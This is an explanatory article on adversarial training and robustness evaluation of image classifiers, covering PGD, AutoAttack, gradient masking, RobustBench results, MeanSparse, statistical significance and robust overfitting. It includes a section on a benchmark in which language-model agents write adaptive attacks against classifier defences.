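# Improving neural network robustness beyond standard adversarial training, and whether the gains replicate

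## Adversarial training and what counts as an improvement on it

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a well-chosen change to the colour values, too small for a person to notice, can turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, developers continually generate adversarial examples against the current version of the network as it learns, and train it to label them correctly.

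*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training the form that later work uses as its baseline. Their best network for small colour photographs labelled about 46% of test images correctly under the hardest attack they tried. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness. Many of them report higher accuracy under attack with a new loss, more data or a bigger network. Whether other researchers can confirm those gains depends partly on what counts as confirmation.

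### The attacker's rules

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how the attacker may change the input. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can use them in any computation, while a black-box attacker has only partial information about the network's inner workings. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues call white-box security the stronger notion in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), and the field's standard tests assume a white-box attacker.

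Most of this research uses the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Programs usually rescale these values from 0–255 to 0–1. A perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes, one per value, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm that the threat model permits.

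A network that resists ℓ∞ attacks may still be vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks, and vice versa, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 input values by 8/255 at once. That perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can instead change a single value by half its full range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

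The usual budgets are conventions. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, assuming that a change within the budget should leave the true label intact. This mostly holds, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of adversarial data. They based this on a small study in which they showed people the CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. If the estimate is right, a score of 100% is the wrong target, since people would reach only about 90%.

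### Datasets, networks and the two accuracies

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same resolution, but in a hundred classes, so each class has a tenth as many training examples. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. The common version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, at much higher resolution. RobustBench has leaderboards for all of these except SVHN.

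Older papers also use MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, but results on it have been a poor guide to harder datasets. Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest attack, with a far larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this may have been easy because rounding each pixel to black or white removes most of the perturbation and gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

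Most of the networks are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks written WRN-d-w, where d is the depth in layers and w is a factor that multiplies the width of each layer. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports about 36 million parameters for WRN-28-10 and about 266 million for WRN-70-16. Passing one image through the larger network takes roughly seven times as much computation.

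A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the network labels correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its measured robust accuracy fell from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

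### The objective and the attack inside it

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on the image itself with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

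$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, 𝒟 for the distribution that images and labels come from, 𝔼 for the average over that distribution, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted perturbation while the weights are fixed. The outer minimum is the trainer's choice of weights that makes the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible.

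Some later methods keep this structure and change L. Many of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. For example, the TRADES loss uses it to compare the predictions for a clean image with those for its altered copy.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

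$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value. The sign function replaces each rate with +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back within it.

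With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a colour value that starts at 100/255 can move anywhere between 92/255 and 108/255. If the gradient's sign is positive at every step, the value (in units of 1/255) rises to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, the limit of its budget. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection clips it back to 108, where it stays as long as the sign remains positive. If the sign then turns negative, because changes in the other 3,071 values have altered the loss, the value drops to 106. Values must also stay within the valid colour range, so one that starts at 252 can rise only to 255.

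In practice PGD begins at a random point within the budget. A value that starts at 105 would go to 107 and then hit the limit on its second step. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 in training on CIFAR-10, and ten is now common. Ten steps are enough to move a value from one edge of the 16-wide range to the other, but seven steps can move it by at most 14.

After the attack, the trainer treats the altered images as ordinary training data and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions because it shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, which are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell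 steadily during training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

A single large step would take much less computation, and earlier work had tried it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but it can fail badly. Tramèr and colleagues showed that training against one-step attacks has a degenerate solution, in which the loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the gradient points the attack in a useless direction. The network then looks robust to the attack it trained on but remains vulnerable to better ones. On one ImageNet network, the average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 would mean the same direction) fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after such training.

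PGD seems to avoid this, at least at the usual settings. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test. RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below their own figure.

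### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Since then, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by about thirty percentage points. These RobustBench entries show the main stages. Where another attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did, the table gives the lower figure.

| Year | What the entry used | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Standard adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
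| 2019 | TRADES loss (budget 0.031, slightly under 8/255) | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network, 50 million generated images | modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

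Successive rows in the table usually differ in several ways, so it is unclear which change produced the gain. The paper behind the 2020 entry has another model on the same leaderboard, a network of the same size trained without extra images, which scores 57.14%. Nearly nine points of the 2020 figure therefore came with the extra images. Debenedetti and colleagues, writing when the record was 71%, called the progress impressive but "still far from satisfactory", and noted that the best models tended to be very large ones from industrial laboratories.

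The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues is in first place. MeanSparse, an operator added to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features, has the highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%. A stronger attack, which substitutes a usable gradient for the operator's own, lowers that score to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks the entry second, behind the Bartoldson network, which MeanSparse was meant to improve. With a second base network, the stronger attack lowered the score from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% for that network without the operator. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% without the operator.

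*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the higher number. It ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust, whereas *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. One published result is higher than the first-place 73.71% but does not appear on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for a transformer trained for 10,000 passes over the data, compared with 2,000 for the WideResNet in the same comparison.

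A method should be judged on both robust and clean accuracy, because training can often raise the first by lowering the second. RobustBench's undefended WRN-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy across the 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists. Where an undefended network of the same architecture was available, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The gap is much smaller at the top of the CIFAR-10 list, which is as real an advance as the rise in robust accuracy.

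### Three senses of replication

When a paper reports that a new method beats standard adversarial training by four points, a sceptic can run three different tests. A *rerun* repeats the experiment with the same data, network and settings to see whether it gives the same result. A *matched comparison* gives the baseline the same advantages as the new method, including training length, tuning effort and extra data, to see whether a gap remains. *Transfer* means trying the method on another dataset, architecture or kind of perturbation.

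A method's reported accuracy can replicate even when its improvement over the baseline does not. Suppose a team reports 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a new method, Q, against 53% for standard adversarial training. A second team runs the published code and gets 56.8%, so the rerun succeeds. A third team then notices that the first team kept the best version of Q's network from the whole training run but took the baseline's network from the end, when its robust accuracy had already declined. When the third team chooses the baseline's network the same way as Q's, it reaches 56.6%, so almost all of the reported improvement came from the unequal selection. A transfer test on CIFAR-100 would not necessarily reveal this, because Q will probably win again if the networks are chosen in the same unequal way.

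A method can also fail to replicate fully and still beat the baseline. If the second team had got only 55%, the rerun would have failed, but Q would have kept half of its advantage if a properly tuned baseline still scored 53%. A method could also pass both tests on CIFAR-10 without making a network more robust to ℓ2 perturbations.

Small gains need extra suspicion under any of the three. On 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 70% has a standard error of almost half a point from the choice of images alone, and variation between training runs adds to it. The 2023 gain from 70.69% to 71.07% is about the size of that standard error. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the error but does not remove it. Some teams also test on fewer images to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test sets, which doubles the standard error,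 and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's for the same models.

Published reruns have had mixed results so far. Wu and colleagues retrained the WRN-28-10 version of the 2023 recipe with generated images, using a different optimiser, and got 67.42%, compared with the original 67.31%. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and found some of the top-performing techniques hard to reproduce exactly, which they took as a sign that those techniques are sensitive to minor changes in the training setup.

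## How robustness is measured and how measurements mislead

A reported robust accuracy can be wrong even if a rerun reproduces it exactly. If the attack in the original paper missed adversarial examples, the same attack will miss them again. Before asking whether a gain replicates, it helps to ask how much of the reported accuracy is due to the network's robustness and how much is due to a weak attack.

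### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

For a network f and n test images, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the network labels image i correctly after the perturbation δ, and 0 otherwise. An image therefore counts only if the network labels it correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only a small number of them. If one causes an error, the image's contribution is certainly 0. If none does, the image may be safe, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Measured accuracy on these images can therefore be too high but never too low. A second attack on the surviving images can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

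Random testing can overstate a system's robustness to attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a capable attacker will look for it directly.

Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no permitted perturbation changes the label of a given image. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the same network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and measured 93.96%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, provable methods were far from competitive at that time, and RobustBench reports only the upper bounds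 that attacks provide.

### Gradient masking and its symptoms

The upper bound is loose when the attack is poor, and gradient masking is a common cause of poor attacks. With masking, adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but following the gradient does not lead to them. If a defence rounds its inputs, a tiny change in a colour value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a defence adds randomness, the gradient is noisy. Training against one-step attacks can also cause masking, as described earlier.

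*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports an extreme case. A network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 had 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Yet its accuracy rose from 71% on clean images to 77% under a one-step attack at 8/255 and 88.5% under a one-step attack at 16/255, so the one-step results alone would suggest that attacks improve the network.

Researchers look for several warning signs:

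- A black-box attack finds errors that white-box attacks miss. White-box attackers know more, so this should almost never happen. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* reports it for two methods, CAAA and SODEF, that intervene at the moment of classification. That 2024 paper attributes the result to gradient masking.
- An unlimited budget still leaves some accuracy. With no limit, an attacker could turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so accuracy should reach zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one iterative attack with the full colour range at its disposal left a small network at 16%.
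- A larger budget barely lowers accuracy. When Gomes doubled the budget of PGD from 8/255 to 16/255, a network trained with a method called adversarial interpolation went from 73.5% to 70.0%. A network trained with PGD at 8/255 went from 29.5% to 8.0%.
- One large step does about as much damage as many small ones, or more.
- Random noise of the permitted size succeeds where the gradient-based attack fails.

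None of these signs is conclusive. In Gomes's tests, a network trained with clipped gradients passed two of the checks. PGD reduced its accuracy to 11.5%, compared with 41.0% under a black-box attack, and an attack with an unlimited budget reduced it to zero. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero at 8/255, so the PGD figure was 11.5 points too high. Carlini and colleagues stress that their much longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

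### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without being tuned for each defence. Its four attacks fail in different circumstances, and an image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all of them.

Two parts are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its result can depend heavily on that choice. This dependence contributed to the errors in early evaluations of logit pairing, a loss covered later. APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It does the same if the best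 loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. Each update also includes part of the previous movement.

The first version maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can become zero through rounding. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the three highest logits are 4 for the correct class, then 2 and 1. Multiplying all logits by 100 raises these to 400, 200 and 100 without changing any decision. The probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

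The second version replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-r}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here r is the logit of the correct class, w is the highest logit of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, the value is (2−4)/(4−1), or −2/3, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The value is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.

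The remaining two parts come from earlier work. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) uses a linear approximation of the border between two classes to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It needs gradients of the logits but not the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can still test networks whose gradients are useless. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack, for up to 5,000 tries.

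Croce and Hein's results for standard adversarial training and four other defences show why the combination matters. The other defences are from Atzmon et al. (2019), Pang et al. (2020), Chan et al. (2020) and Xiao et al. (2020). All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031 for Atzmon et al. and Xiao et al.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
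|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On standard adversarial training, the three gradient-based parts agree to within half a point. On the Atzmon network, cross-entropy fails because the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein confirmed this by dividing the logits by a constant, which made ordinary PGD work much better. FAB found nothing on the Xiao network, where Square Attack was the strongest part. DLR was the most dependable across all the deterministic networks they tested. It was never more than 12 points behind the best part, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points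 behind.

### What happened to published claims in 2020

Croce and Hein then applied AutoAttack to over 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them recent conference papers. Of 49 deterministic networks, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The other network scored 0.03 points above its reported figure, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. For the nine randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step to reduce the noise. Accuracy fell for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven.

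The individual differences call for some caution because a few papers had measured robustness on a subset of the test images, and Croce and Hein retrained the network from the published code when the original weights were unavailable. However, neither of these factors explains a fall of 30 points.

The drops in robust accuracy were very uneven. TRADES lost 3.35 points, a method with unlabelled images lost 2.97, and the public version of the standard adversarially trained network lost 3.00 from a published 47.04%. The gaps between these three methods therefore barely changed, and in that sense their gains survived. But seven of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 were reported to beat standard adversarial training, with accuracies above 47%, and then scored below its 44.04%. One of the seven, the adversarial interpolation network, fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%.

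### Admission to RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack and excluded the kinds of network on which it is least reliable. An entry must have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules exclude some methods that may be useful, and Croce and colleagues said they would relax them if reliable standard tests became available.

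An entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the maintainers use to run the evaluation themselves. They can list a network temporarily without its weights, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it.

The Xiao network in the table satisfied all the restrictions, but Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now also prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks.

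### The case for adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation. Existing attacks and their default settings come from experience with existing defences, so there is little reason to expect them to work equally well on a new one. Carlini and colleagues also invoke Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a security system should remain secure when the attacker knows how it works.

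The attacker looks for the component that stops ordinary attacks and works around it. If the component has no useful gradient, the attacker can leave it unchanged in the forward pass and substitute the gradient of a similar smooth function in the backward pass, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If the defence also rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker adds a term to the loss so that the perturbed image passes that check too.

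The strength of an adaptive attack, however, depends on the skill and patience of whoever designs it, so a network whose attacker spent a month on it may score lower than an equally robust network whose attacker spent an afternoon. The designers of a defence also have little incentive to break it. Croce and colleagues note that several published defences had come with adaptive evaluations, and that a group led by Tramèr still broke many of them in 2020 with better adaptive attacks. A fixed test like AutoAttack gives up some strength in order to test every network the same way.

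### Whether AutoAttack is enough

AutoAttack seems to be close to the strongest attack available against ordinary networks trained with variants of PGD. An early RobustBench snapshot lists three leading networks whose creators had added another strong attack to AutoAttack, which lowered their scores by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 points. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which researchers have attacked for years, the best two attacks differed by 0.03 points. These small differences make a large hidden error in the scores less likely, although all the attacks might miss the same weaknesses.

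One known reason attacks miss errors is a form of gradient masking called imbalanced gradients. Many attacks try to raise the margin, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. If the correct-class logit is ten times as sensitive to small changes near an image, the margin's gradient points almost entirely towards lowering that logit. The attack may then use up its budget in that direction, even though raising the wrong-class logit would have produced an error. The margin decomposition attack addresses this by optimizing one logit at a time before optimizing the whole margin.

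Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a survey and testing framework, that margin decomposition was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. That count does not show how much the measured accuracy differed, which could be a tenth of a point or ten points. The result is still a reason to run both attacks when a claimed improvement is small. Talluri also mentions that even a familiar loss, TRADES, can mask gradients at certain settings.

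MeanSparse, the operator with the highest AutoAttack score for CIFAR-10, is a harder test. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a finished, adversarially trained network and leave its weights alone. They run the training images through it once and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel of internal features. Then they insert an operator before the activation functions:

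$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here a_in is a feature value, μ and σ are its channel's mean and standard deviation, and α sets the width of a dead zone around the mean. If μ is 0.40, σ is 0.20 and α is 0.25, any value between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.40, and other values pass unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. Amini and colleagues chose α by testing a range of values and keeping one that raised robustness without much loss of clean accuracy. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, the operator raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.57 points, to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%.

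The operator also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. The output is constant inside the dead zone, so the gradient is zero even where a small change to the input would make the output jump. For example, if a feature has the value 0.43, moving it to 0.44 doesn't change the output, but moving it to 0.46 raises the output from 0.40 to 0.46.

Amini and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the gain was more than masking. First, on a small ResNet-18, the operator with α at 0.20 raised accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, from 57.37% to 60.30%. But flat regions can also hamper a random search, because many small changes leave the output unchanged. Square Attack was also much weaker than APGD on this network, so the usual warning sign of masking, a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one, would not have appeared.

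Second, they designed an adaptive attack that maximises cross-entropy minus a penalty for changing features that fall in the operator's dead zone on the clean image. The penalty concentrates the perturbation on features the operator lets through. Without the operator, the ResNet-18 scored 51.56% under 50-step PGD. With α at 0.20, it scored 53.89% under PGD and 53.56% under the adaptive attack; with α at 0.35, it scored 55.50% and 55.26%. Most of the gain therefore remained under the adaptive attack. But this attack still relies on the operator's own gradient, which is zero in the dead zone, and the penalty discourages it from pushing features out of the dead zone, which may be the most effective way to attack.

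The attack behind the lower RobustBench score deals with the zero gradient directly, and under it MeanSparse's 1.57-point gain on the record network becomes a 0.61-point loss. The adaptive test on the ResNet-18 does not contradict this, because it used a weaker approach on a different network. The best current evidence is that MeanSparse does not improve robustness on CIFAR-10, even though its AutoAttack score is reproducible.

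### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks would be a better standard if they took less expert time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write such attacks. They gave an agent a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and counted the defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

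Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences in the exercises, while the most successful agent on real code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51. On the real code, that agent got a working version of the classifier in 31 cases, usable gradients in 22, a successful one-step attack in 13 and a successful multi-step attack in 11. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in handling old and untidy code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in the outdated first version of TensorFlow. When gradients existed but were misleading, the agent never found the right repair.

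These results are from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do, because agents have since become much better at long programming tasks. A broken entry doesn't prove that the method itself fails, because some implementations were simplified or had imperfect settings.

To assemble the benchmark, the team selected 211 papers with distinct defences and public code, and tried to run the code for each. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, and only 46 papers remained. The team did not conclude that the other papers were wrong, but an outsider with a few hours to spare could not have checked the results for most of these defences.

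### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would leave the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of images. If a network's robust accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a network scores 70% on 10,000 images, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000, or 0.46 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 0.9 points to either side. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, where one network scored 27.6%. The standard error for that score is 1.4 points.

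Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of images that only the new network labels correctly under attack, and c the number that only the old network labels correctly. McNemar's test uses approximately

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 95% level. The 2023 gain of 0.38 points at the top of the CIFAR-10 list amounts to 38 images out of 10,000. For z to exceed 1.96, the two networks must disagree on fewer than about 376 images, just under 4% of the test set. With 376 disagreements, the new network would win 207 and lose 169. If the networks disagreed on 10% of the images, z would be only 1.2, and a gain would need to reach about 0.62 points to be significant.

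Leaderboards list overall accuracies but not the images on which two networks disagree, so readers cannot do this calculation from the published scores. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lists the images on which only one of two attacks succeeded and applies an exact McNemar test to them. Papers on defences could easily do the same when comparing networks.

This kind of significance test compares two particular networks. Training the same recipe again with a different random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the images, so the score changes somewhat. To show that one recipe is better than another, a team has to train several networks with each. A significance test also cannot correct for a weak attack. The MeanSparse gain under AutoAttack was 157 images, which would be significant even if the two networks' results differed on more than half of the test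 set, but a better attack erased it.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses on ordinary images. VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the RobustBench networks with both matched undefended networks and the best undefended networks of any architecture. The numbers below come from the paper's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

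| Leaderboard | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust | Best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 93.80% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 74.87% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 77.94% | 91.00% |

The ten most robust networks are 5.85 points behind the best undefended one on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, and 21.21 points behind on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training does not account for all of these gaps, because the best undefended networks use different architectures. Bunzel found an undefended reference for 184 of the 186 robust networks, but 94 of those references are substitutes from a related architecture. For WRN-70-16, for example, the substitute is the smaller WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, only ten of the 38 networks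 have an exact match, and including the substitutes raises the average gap from 14.0 to 17.5 points.

The clean accuracy of robust networks has improved unevenly. For CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget, the mean fell from 86.99% among those published in 2019 to 84.56% in 2020, then rose to 93.16% in 2023 and fell to 91.42% in 2024. The best undefended network had reached 99.37% by 2019.

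## Early stopping, weight decay and other training settings

Even when a stronger attack corrects inflated scores, a comparison between methods can still be unfair if they were trained with different settings. In 2020, several teams found that routine settings, such as when training stops, can change robust accuracy by as much as the gains claimed for many new methods.

### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image classifier's test accuracy tends to keep rising slowly even after the model labels every training image correctly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on test images. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes over the training images. After epochs 100 and 150 they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten. Robust test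 accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this decline robust overfitting. Clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The decline appeared on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates under PGD attacks of five to ten steps into accuracies.

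| Dataset | Norm | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

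The ImageNet figures are the weakest evidence. Rice and colleagues got them by continuing to train two networks that another group had released. The results also varied widely from epoch to epoch, and the paper gives three different budgets for the ℓ2 experiment.

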